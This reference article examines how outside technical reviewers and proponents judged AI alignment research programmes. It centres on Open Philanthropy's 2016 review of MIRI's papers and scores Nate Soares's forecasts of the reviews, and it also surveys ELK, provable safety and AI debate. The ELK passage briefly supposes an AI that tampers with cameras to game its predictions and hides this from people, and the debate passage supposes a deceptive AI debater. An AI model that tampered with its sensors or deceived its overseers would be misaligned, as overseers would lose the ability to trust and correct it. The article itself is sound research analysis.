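# Outside technical reviews of ambitious AI alignment programmes and the proponents' own estimates

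## What outside reviews and proponents' estimates each measure

Some AI safety research programmes try to solve in advance, mostly on paper, a problem that their members expect to matter once AI systems become far more capable than people. Nobody can check directly whether such work will succeed while it is under way, so funders and readers have to rely on the often differing judgments of outside experts and of proponents (the people who work on a programme or argue for it in public).

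In the best-documented case, from 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It commissioned eight academics to review MIRI's recent papers and had its own four technical advisers review them too. Before sending out the papers, it asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say, and MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote down his predictions as percentages. The reviews were mostly unenthusiastic, much as he had expected. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce the risks from AI. MIRI (2016) replied that it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction, because they had led to a stronger result it had not yet published. It added that if the reviewers had missed this, either its exposition was weak or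 the work's importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

The two sides drew different lessons from the same reviews. MIRI had also warned in advance that reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. This is a convenient belief to hold about one's own work. If the warning is right, a poor review is almost no evidence against a programme, because a good programme and a bad one would get much the same review.

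### Long shots without an early test

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want and value. Parts of it are fairly easy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Hardly anyone could control a robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one. Some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and alignment is hardest there. A system much more capable than its supervisors would give many such answers.

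A programme aimed at that situation gets little early feedback. The systems it was meant for did not exist when the work began, and success on a simpler system is limited evidence because people can check that system's answers anyway. In 2018 dialogue models were still too weak for a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues ran their one experiment on images of handwritten digits. MIRI's researchers expected a longer wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, wrote that safety gains from deployable solutions might be "a long time coming", in an email reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

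Four such programmes have drawn enough published judgment to compare.

MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its Agent Foundations programme studies how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust itself. Much of the work MIRI submitted in 2016 dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or compute, such as whether a remote digit of π is a 7.

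The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. ARC considers this problem central to alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show, and so might tamper with the cameras. Its prediction model would contain the information that the cameras had been tampered with, and the difficulty is to extract that information.

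Proponents of provable safety want AI to be deployed only with a mathematical proof of safety or a proven bound on harm. The best-known framework, from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI and its surroundings behave, a safety specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides the guarantee.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate, a method that trains two AIs to argue against each other before a weaker judge so that the judge can reach true answers. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they left the question of where that holds to experiments.

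### Four quantities

Someone who calls a programme unimpressive or promising may be answering any of four questions. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, distinguished some of them in his email to MIRI before the reviews.

*Technical quality* is whether results are correct, new and hard to obtain. Beckstead wanted the external reviewers to assess the argumentation, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how far the results improved the understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations. He expressly left AI risk out of their task. The review forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) measure difficulty by whether a graduate student could get about as far in a month or only a few people in the field could do so in six. A computer scientist from a neighbouring subfield can judge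 that without holding any opinion on where AI is heading.

*Relevance* is whether the results, if correct, would make real AI systems safer. The four technical advisers were asked to assess this. Nobody can determine relevance from the proofs, since it depends on what kind of AI people build. The advisers largely agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This judgment about mathematics includes a forecast about technology, so a reader who expected AI to be developed another way could accept every technical criticism in the reviews and still rate the agenda highly.

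One MIRI paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, shows how far quality and relevance can come apart. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project at once, while an adviser called the same paper "less promising than usual" as safety research. (A second adviser rated it "fairly typical", so even the low mark for relevance was not unanimous.)

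The opposite combination is also possible, and Yudkowsky expected it. He thought that the techniques people could really use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, so simple that a reviewer would think he could have come up with them himself. If so, a question about difficulty counts against the work that matters most. But trivial ideas also look simple, and Yudkowsky's remark gives a reviewer no way to tell them from the useful ones.

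Beckstead also asked the advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, setting aside whether the agenda had merit. This question fits neither heading neatly. Answering it means judging quality by the programme's own standard, which is awkward for someone who doubts that standard.

*Success probability* is a stated chance that a programme reaches its goal, and it means little unless the goal and conditions are also stated. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes ELK as "unsolved in the worst case", meaning that for every training strategy ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the AI gives plainly bad answers despite knowing better. They added that such cases may or may not arise in practice. Someone could therefore consistently give, for illustration, a 20% chance to a solution that survives every describable case and a 70% chance to a method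 that works in the systems companies actually build. Provable safety requires a similar distinction, because the guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is relative to a world model. A proof can be valid while it remains uncertain whether that model fits the world.

Open Philanthropy's review forms had no question about the programme's probability of success. Soares's percentages are his estimates of how likely a reviewer was to answer "good", "meh" or "bad", not of how likely the programme was to succeed. He could have been right about the reviewers' answers and wrong about the programme, or vice versa.

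A funder ultimately has to judge a programme's *value compared with other uses of the money*. This is roughly how much a grant raises the probability of success, multiplied by the value of success and divided by the cost, compared with the same figure for the best alternative. A programme that is unlikely to succeed and has no other funder can therefore be a better use of the money than a likely success that others would have funded anyway.

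Open Philanthropy reasoned partly along these lines. It decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years because it had doubts about the research, but it still gave $500,000. One reason was that MIRI could expect less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy might support. Other reasons were unrelated to the papers under review, such as MIRI's early role in making the alignment problem known and the staff time the review had taken. Open Philanthropy's staff felt that one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant is a poor guide to what anyone thought of the theorems.

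### How formal each outside judgment was

The MIRI review is by far the most formal of the outside reviews. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, gave them specific questions, kept their identities private, obtained the proponents' forecast in writing beforehand and published all the external reviews of the three completed papers. The exercise was still small, with at most two external readers per paper. The result that MIRI found more impressive than its older work had no external readers, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential at the time. MIRI also nominated the papers, though Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff.

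The advisers were less clearly outsiders than the academics were. Two of the four, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, went on to write the debate paper with Geoffrey Irving, and Christiano later co-wrote the ELK report. They were outside MIRI but had their own views about what research would make AI safe. Even so, Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suspected that this might be because he understood the problem more deeply.

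ELK ranks a distant second. ARC offered outsiders prizes, but for proposed solutions, and it judged the entries itself. The people who published verdicts on the programme did so unasked. Provable safety ranks third because its critics also came forward on their own and no comparable prize drew in other outsiders. For both programmes, this limits what anyone can infer from the criticism as a whole. People with no strong view seldom write an essay about someone else's research agenda, and those who find it sound may see no need to say so. The critics are therefore not a representative sample of outside opinion, and their number doesn't show how many outsiders agree with them. Any one of them may still be right, so readers have to weigh each argument.

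Debate ranks last because people working on the method reported the fault that matters most for the comparison. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument is wrong somewhere but neither debater can find the faulty step, and they called their own earlier hope for debate "overly optimistic". Christiano had helped to propose the method, and Beth Barnes was working on it at OpenAI when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her about it.

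Debate is a useful contrast case because its proponents lowered their own assessment of the programme after testing it with human debaters, without a funder or hostile reader forcing them to. This is evidence against the view that proponents simply cannot see the faults in their work. At least some of them also kept working on debate. Irving is among the researchers behind *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which offers a conditional repair. The programme was still producing papers in September 2026, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

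### Three explanations of the gap

Proponents and outsiders often disagree, for several possible reasons. Proponents may overrate their work because they have put years into it and believed in it from the start. Reviewers may lack the context to judge it, a worry that Open Philanthropy itself raised when it wrote that few people clearly had the right background to evaluate MIRI's research. Or the two sides may be answering different questions, in which case one can rate the technical quality low and the other can have high hopes for the work's relevance without either being mistaken.

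## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five items. Three were finished papers, one on proof-checking software and two on logical uncertainty. The others were a draft by Vadim Kosoy, *Optimal Predictors*, and a result that had not yet been written up, logical induction, which MIRI presented in person.

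Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it hoped to learn what one more new hire would contribute. It was also wary of MIRI's older work because Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have collaborated on some of it. The review therefore covers recent MIRI research and overrepresents the work of newer staff.

Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the four written items. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two external reviewers read each of the written items on logical uncertainty, but only one read the paper on proof-checking, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risk, reviewed logical induction after hearing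 it presented. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safe AI, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. At the end, he and the advisers spent a day comparing impressions with Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

Open Philanthropy published all five external reviews of the three finished papers and four of the advisers' reviews. There must have been six adviser reviews, but only three of the four advisers gave permission to publish. The reviews of Kosoy's draft, which were very mixed, remain private, as do those of logical induction. The grant page gives Open Philanthropy's conclusions about the agenda but not the detailed reasoning, which Open Philanthropy meant to add later. Outsiders can therefore check the verdict on the finished papers fairly well but can hardly check the one on the whole agenda.

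### Proofs about programs that check proofs

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, starts from a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will treat its own successor in the same way, so the original program has to rely on a proof-checker much like its own. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent logical system that can express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It can still prove the consistency of a slightly weaker system.

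Fallenstein and Kumar use this in HOL, a higher-order logic in which people write proofs for a computer to check. They build a copy of HOL inside HOL and add the assumption that *n* enormous nested sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. They then show that any statement provable in the inner copy with *n* of these sets is true in the outer logic if *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that can be updated *n* times can therefore approve a successor that can be updated *n* − 1 times, and each successor relies on one fewer set. Their prototype proves these theorems automatically.

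The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported a tower of such reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. This is easily the most favourable review in Open Philanthropy's collection. Its estimate of about 20 qualified people reflects both the difficulty of the work and how few people know mathematical logic and can implement it in software. Someone with both skills could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer added that universities could train a few such people every year but mostly put their resources into more fashionable topics.

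The same reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not run any self-updating program through their method and did not seem to have built a proof-checker that runs inside HOL, which the application would need. The reviewer also thought the approach might fail at scale in ways nobody could predict, but still wanted the work to continue, ideally with a case study whose benefits would be clear to expert programmers who had never used a proof assistant.

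The two advisers had few objections to the technical work, and one thought it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, although both said they were poorly qualified to judge it. Both doubted its relevance because they thought the AI systems people build would probably not reason by proving theorems. One argued that a system which judges its own reliability from the kind of evidence humans use would probably never encounter the Gödelian problem. This adviser still rated the paper "fairly typical" of safety research, because its assumptions were only moderately less plausible than those behind some other work and the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held. The other adviser thought less of the paper, expecting that if AI did reason by proving theorems, there would be more time to solve the problem and easier ways around it, such as letting a system rewrite only certain components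 as long as each kept some fairly weak property.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) set a standard for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The reviewers knew the paper by its earlier title, *Uniform Coherence*.

An assignment of probabilities is *coherent* if every theorem gets probability 1 and, when statements provably exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute such an assignment, because the output of any computation that finishes is a theorem, and a coherent assignment already gives it probability 1. Earlier researchers had settled for programs whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But such a program can give a statement any probability until it finds a proof, so coherence in the limit doesn't help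 someone who needs an estimate before then.

Inductive coherence repairs part of this. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that the program gives to a statement φ in its *n*th round of work. Take three lists of statements that some simple program can write out quickly (formally, in time polynomial in *n*), and suppose one can prove, for every *n*, that exactly one of the three *n*th entries is true. The main condition is that

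Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

A second condition requires the probability of a contradiction to go to 0. A third requires the probabilities to converge along any list in which each statement implies the next.

The condition is stronger than it looks because the program has to assign a probability to the *n*th statement in round *n*. If the first list consists entirely of theorems and the other two of contradictions, the contradictions' probabilities go to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must go to 1. The program must therefore assign high probability to the theorems about as fast as the simple program can write them out, even if their proofs lengthen too quickly to be found in time.

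Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. It runs random programs, treats their outputs as claims about which statements are true, and discards claims that it can refute with proofs up to a certain length. A statement's probability is its chance of surviving this process.

Both external reviewers were unenthusiastic, though neither reported an error. Neither estimated how hard the results had been to get. One thought the theorems seemed correct and the writing clear, but could not see why these properties were the right ones to want, or why anyone should care about lists in which each statement implies the next. The algorithm's running time is double-exponential in *n*. If it took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, round 5 would need about four billion steps and round 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer guessed that any scheme meeting the standard would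 be about as slow, and pointed out that the paper did not discuss this although its subject was reasoning with limited computing power. Soares replied that existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot be computed, so a computable algorithm was progress.

This reviewer also suspected that no procedure could determine how close the program's current probability was to its final value. This is correct and follows from what the paper says about coherence. With such a procedure, one could run the program until its answer was close enough and so compute a coherent assignment to any accuracy, which is impossible. The argument applies to every program that becomes coherent in the limit, so it is a good reason to doubt that the whole approach will help anyone make decisions, but a weaker reason to mark down this paper.

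The other external reviewer called the paper's importance largely subjective and asked for natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible odds and its predecessors do not. This reviewer understood the paper as aiming to assign a probability of roughly 1/10 to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, while making the probabilities for the ten possible digits sum to 1. The paper offers only the second kind of guarantee, and Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example in their conclusion to show what their standard does not ensure.

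After looking at two or three other MIRI papers, the first reviewer closed with a harsher remark, that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had read those papers carelessly and asked readers to be very sceptical of part of this remark for that reason. The reviewer was also enthusiastic about the general area.

The one published adviser review of *Inductive Coherence* addresses safety more directly. It argues that a system that misses some pattern can be perfectly safe if it stays suitably unsure of what it has not proved. But an inductively coherent system may be certain of something false today, provided that more computation would eventually correct it. The standard constrains the system's long-run behaviour, while a real system has to act after limited computation. As an example of research they would like to see, the adviser described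 work on Q-learning, a common way of training an AI by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good the AI's situation is, and researchers had found a variant that corrects this. The adviser placed *Inductive Coherence* between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but admitted that they might well have misjudged it.

### Forecasting when answers come late

The π example requires a different ability, which is to notice how often things turn out true and use that frequency as a probability. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study a version of this problem in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. A program sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of larger ones, and it can follow the advice of a set of forecasters. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the program waits longer and longer to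 find out whether it was right.

They show with coin tosses why this is awkward. The program must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, always before it sees how that coin landed. The best forecast is 50% every time, which loses a quarter of a point per prediction under squared error, a standard scoring rule. A forecaster who always says "heads" loses nothing on a head and a full point on a tail. But the latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, this forecaster's average loss falls to a tenth of a point or less, however badly it did on earlier coins. Ranking forecasters by total loss therefore never settles on the one who says 50%.

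Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the result of each is known before the next is made, so a gambler gets only one bet per coin. They prove that if one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, given what anyone could have observed, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence will eventually be just as good. They call EvOp impractical and say that even "weak" is too kind a word for their bounds on how long this takes.

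This paper got the worst reviews. One external reviewer found that the proof did not establish the result because of a problem in Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. The lemma treats the number of spaced-out comparisons as if it carried no information, but that number is itself random and depends on later observations. Knowing it could therefore change the probability of an outcome that the proof treats as equally likely to help either side. The proof also applied a bound for fixed numbers to a random one, and assumed without argument that a certain series of observations formed a Markov chain (a process in which the next step depends only on the current state). The reviewer suspected that these problems could be fixed with considerable effort, and suggested how. MIRI later posted clarifications and updated the paper.

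The two external reviewers also disagreed about how difficult the results were. The one who found the gaps thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would then need perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

The longer estimate is more credible. The paper's main theorem is about the quality of EvOp's predictions, but the second reviewer justified the shorter estimate by saying that the paper shows only that its algorithm finishes in finite time, which is easy. Lemma 7 also suggests that the difficulty was in turning a simple idea into a valid proof. Still, an estimate of weeks is hardly flattering, and Soares himself conceded that the algorithm was pretty easy to come up with.

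The second reviewer also doubted the coin example, believing that the honest forecaster does well on average by the usual measure. Whether it does depends on when one picks the rival to compare it with. If one picks the rival before the coins fall, no gambler can expect to beat 50%. The corrected paper instead compares the forecaster with whichever rival turned out best. If the rivals also include a gambler who always says "tails", one of the two gamblers will be far ahead at the end of every run.

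The first reviewer also asked why the paper had neglected the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks as its losses grow. In the coin example, that method would have ended each run with most of the weight on whichever gambler had just been lucky, so the paper had the stronger argument on this point.

The paper answered the objection about computing power less well. The problem arises only because computing power is limited, and the first reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to attack it with infinitely many forecasters and no limit on computation. The adviser whose review was published added that the theorem assumes most of what one would like to know. If some forecaster is already known to predict long computations as well as short ones, it is not very surprising that a program can learn to follow it. This adviser found logical uncertainty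 very interesting and thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's general approach, since methods that people understand in theory are probably safer, but rated the paper as safety research no higher than "no special claim to relevance".

That review also includes an update, written after a discussion with other reviewers, in which the adviser describes a link to safety that they had not originally appreciated. So the advisers' opinions were not fully independent, and the discussion made one of them a little more favourable.

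### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. MIRI itself called the reviews "generally negative". With the advisers' help, Open Philanthropy estimated that the papers together amounted to roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the word "unsupervised" was important because a student with a good supervisor would get much more done in that time.

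This comparison is still associated with MIRI, but it covers only the reviewed papers, so dividing it by MIRI's payroll would not measure efficiency. It also suits *Asymptotic Convergence*, which presents a simple idea with a loose proof and overlooks some of the existing literature, better than it suits the HOL paper. The HOL paper's reviewer estimated it at under a year of combined work, which is compatible with the total, but also thought that hardly anyone had the skills to begin.

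Open Philanthropy was more confident that MIRI had made limited progress than that its agenda had low potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. Some thought a solution could help but would be hard to reach, and some saw significant value in versions of the agenda if MIRI pursued them effectively.

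Open Philanthropy said it doubted its own assessment partly because Christiano was more optimistic. It suspected that he understood the problem more deeply, but his optimism could also reflect sympathy with an approach he had once worked on. Readers cannot resolve this from the published reviews, which are anonymous and omit one adviser's, because they cannot tell whether Christiano's are included.

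Open Philanthropy declined to give $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It still gave $500,000, partly because of what MIRI might become and whom it might bring into the field. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, which Open Philanthropy had not reviewed in depth because so little work on it existed. Open Philanthropy thought this work might turn out better, but worried that MIRI would have less of an advantage there. It expected the grant to increase the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety without drawing many of them away from the leading AI laboratories, where it guessed they would do more good. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents more likely than most people in the field did, and Open Philanthropy valued having some unusually pessimistic researchers concentrate on how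 the standard approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. It was concerned that MIRI's staff, apart from the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had very little practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 largely for the signal it would send. The grant was similar in size to what Open Philanthropy expected to give its better academic grantees, though not the very best, and it did not meet all of MIRI's needs. Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To keep its funding at that point, MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that Agent Foundations mattered, impressive results from the machine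 learning agenda, or some other new benefit. MIRI's researchers almost immediately wrote up the result that no external reviewer had seen, and the paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), offered one possible case of this kind for Agent Foundations.

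## What MIRI predicted the reviewers would say

Before the papers went out, Nick Beckstead emailed Soares and Yudkowsky to ask how they expected the reviews to turn out. He suggested they assign a probability to each of four answers: "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". He wanted one set of probabilities for the external reviewers and two for the technical advisers, one on progress with MIRI's agenda and one on importance for AI risk. He also asked which results Open Philanthropy should treat as informative, given that it lacked MIRI's context, and invited them to propose something better if they thought the exercise was a waste of time. He thought having their answers before the reviews came in might help Open Philanthropy interpret the reviews.

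MIRI was sensible to write down numerical predictions before reading the reviews, because a research group can always find an explanation for a bad review afterwards, without any risk of being shown wrong.

Soares sent percentages for the four written items, but warned that he had not thought very hard about them and that they would probably change if he did. The table lists them in the order bad / meh / good.

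| Paper | External reviewers | Advisers, on progress | Advisers, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 / 60 / 20 | 15 / 40 / 45 | 45 / 35 / 20 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 / 57 / 8 | a bit lower than for *Inductive Coherence* | similar to *Inductive Coherence* |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40 / 35 / 25 | similar to the two above, but more "not sure" | similar to the two above |
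| HOL reflection | 25 / 65 / 10 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 55 / 30 / 15 |

He dropped Beckstead's fourth answer even though he expected several papers to confuse their readers, so his "meh" probably includes some people who would not understand them. He also expected the advisers to rate progress much more favourably than importance, so in effect he thought they might well say that MIRI was making progress on problems that did not matter much.

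In his published reply, Soares proposes no alternative to the reviews and doesn't say which results should change Open Philanthropy's mind. The second omission is more serious. He said what he expected to happen, but a reader can't tell from his email what he would have accepted as evidence against the research itself.

### Scoring the forecasts for external reviewers

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast of this kind. The verdict that occurs counts as 1 and the other two count as 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. It is 0 if the forecaster was certain of the right verdict and 2 if the forecaster was certain of a wrong one. Someone who knows nothing and gives each verdict one chance in three always scores 0.667.

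The reviewers did not use the words "good", "meh" and "bad", so anyone scoring the forecasts has to translate. The HOL paper's review is clearly "good". Both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* are fairly described as "meh", since neither reviewer reported an error and neither was impressed. For the HOL paper the score is

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.65 − 0)² + (0.10 − 1)² ≈ 1.30,

which is very poor, while each *Inductive Coherence* review scores 0.24.

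The reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* are harder to classify. One reviewer could not confirm the main theorem and another thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge, so both reviews most naturally count as "bad". But the first reviewer also said that the results were new and that the proof could probably be repaired, so a generous reader might call at least that review "meh". Each review scores 0.75 if it counts as "bad" and 0.31 if it counts as "meh".

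If both are coded "bad", the mean over the five reviews is about 0.66, almost exactly what a forecaster with no knowledge would get. Coding both as "meh" lowers it to about 0.48, which is clearly better. The harsher *Inductive Coherence* review could also count as "bad", which would add 0.16 to either figure. The coding and arithmetic are this reference's own, and five reviews prove little, especially since four of them cover only two papers.

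Soares's percentages were also too spread out to score very well. Even if they had been exactly right as probabilities, his expected mean would have been about 0.54. The results were above or below that depending on the coding, so they give no strong reason to call him a good or a bad forecaster.

A simpler check, which avoids most of the trouble with coding, is to add up his chances of "good" over the five reviews. The expected number of "good" reviews was 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.66, and there was one. By this measure, MIRI did not overestimate how impressed outsiders would be. If anything, it was slightly too pessimistic, but five reviews are too few for the difference between 0.66 and 1 to be meaningful.

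Soares expected reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to be much like those from IJCAI, a large AI conference, which he had already forwarded to Open Philanthropy. He did not generally expect any of the papers to do better than that. Because his forecast was partly based on how academics had already reacted, it was more reliable but less impressive.

His predictions were more accurate about the reasons than the numbers. He thought most readers of *Inductive Coherence* would find it well written and correct but would not quite see what problem it solved or what use it had, and one reviewer said nearly the same. He also thought some readers would complain about missing citations. Both reviewers named related research that the paper had overlooked, though neither dwelt on it. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, he gave a high probability to the complaint that the paper ignored obvious simplifications from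 online learning. The first external reviewer asked why it had not used the existing framework for delayed feedback, and an adviser wondered whether its proof was needlessly complicated.

Soares said he was "highly uncertain" about his forecast for Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors*. He expected most readers to give up on the unfinished draft and the few who understood it to find it promising. This fits the mixed reception that Open Philanthropy reported, but nobody can score the forecast without the private reviews.

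### The paper that impressed and the proof that did not

The forecast for the HOL paper was clearly wrong. Soares gave it a 10% chance of a "good" review, lower than for *Inductive Coherence* or Kosoy's unfinished draft, but it was the only paper whose external reviewer was enthusiastic. He had expected most readers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The reviewer explained in the opening summary why the theorems did not rule it out, and found the paper "exceptionally well-written".

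Soares's forecast was too low, probably in part because he seems to have been imagining computer scientists in general, most of whom know little about this area of logic. Open Philanthropy looked for someone with the right background, and the one person it found knew the earlier attempts well enough to list them.

Soares also doubted that anyone would say much in favour of the paper's relevance to AI, because he recalled that it left out its AI motivation. This reason did not fit the question, since Beckstead's email had told him that the external reviewers would not be judging AI risk. The reviewer still saw the relevance, and named the link to self-updating software as one of the paper's two conceptual advances.

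Soares, MIRI's director, thought outside academics would prefer another paper, on the problem of how several agents can learn to predict one another when each one's beliefs must leave some room for what the others will really do (the grain of truth problem). He put its chance of a "good" external review at 40% or more, higher than for any of the papers Open Philanthropy sent out. This paper was not sent to reviewers, so the published reviews don't show whether he was right, and his misjudgment of the HOL paper is a reason not to assume that he was.

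The other wrong prediction matters more because it was about the quality of the work as well as how reviewers would react to it. Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, though he expected some to think they had found one, especially in the HOL paper. Instead, a reviewer who knew the literature on delayed feedback found gaps in the central proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, which Soares co-wrote.

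Soares accepted the criticism, calling the proof "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor had posted clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper. In them she confirmed that the quantities in Lemma 7 depend only on what the forecaster had observed by the time of the prediction, and that the series does form a Markov chain, as the proof had assumed. In his written reply, Soares did not separately address the reviewer's other objection, that the proof applies a bound for fixed numbers to a random one. The reviewer had suggested a fairly simple fix for that step.

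How badly MIRI missed depends on which of two predictions is used. Soares had also said he would be surprised if anyone called this paper's result incorrect, and no one quite did. The reviewer said only that the proof as written failed to establish the result. Soares's "a bit lax" is milder than the reviewer's language, and Taylor's note on the proof is titled "Errata". Even on the most charitable reading, a careful outsider found a problem in the mathematics that MIRI had not expected anyone to find. This is the clearest case in the exercise of MIRI being too confident about its own work rather than wrong about its audience.

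The reviews also count against the idea that unenthusiastic reviewers must have misunderstood the work. The reviewer who found the gaps was clearly a specialist. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was working on a neighbouring topic, how to make good decisions with limited computing power, and still thought MIRI's version of the problem was the less interesting one.

### The advisers

On importance for AI risk, the advisers were about as unenthusiastic as Soares had expected. Their four published ratings ranged from "less promising than usual" to "fairly typical", and none amounts to a "good". If one uses the *Inductive Coherence* figures for *Asymptotic Convergence* too, his predictions imply about 0.7 "good" ratings among the four, so getting none is unsurprising.

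The forecasts on progress are harder to check, because the review forms had no question about progress on MIRI's agenda. The closest question was how far a paper's results would address the obstacle MIRI was worried about, if that obstacle was real. Both advisers answered favourably about the HOL paper, and one called it "a meaningful step forward". For the two papers about logical uncertainty, the answers were that the results did not do much, or did not do "very much at all".

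Soares had given "good" a 50% chance for the HOL paper, 45% for *Inductive Coherence*, and slightly less for *Asymptotic Convergence*. Two favourable answers out of four is about what he should have expected, but they were not in the area that most interested MIRI. In his email, he had suggested that if the advisers had an afternoon to talk with MIRI, they should spend it on logical uncertainty rather than the HOL paper. Two adviser reviews of the logical uncertainty papers remain unpublished, so the comparison is incomplete. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, a less favourable judgment than his forecasts would suggest.

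Soares was largely right about why the advisers would find the question awkward. He thought that the advisers other than Christiano would not feel they understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was unsure what obstacle MIRI had in mind, and offered guesses. Soares also thought, without much confidence, that an adviser who judged the progress "bad" would do so because the mathematics seemed easy or the solution obvious. The *Asymptotic Convergence* reviewer wrote that the result was already obvious at a high level and not very novel or difficult. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* objected instead that its guarantees concern only long-run behaviour.

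Soares would have been very surprised if an adviser who was confident of understanding both the paper and why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty had still found that the paper had no bearing on the subject. Neither published review fits that description.

Soares also gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see real progress in the two logical uncertainty papers taken together, but outsiders cannot check this because the reviews are anonymous.

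### Yudkowsky's argument about simple ideas

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy also had a longer argument from Yudkowsky about what progress in AI safety looks like, in the email that Soares later reprinted. If correct, the argument would explain why reviewers might undervalue good work.

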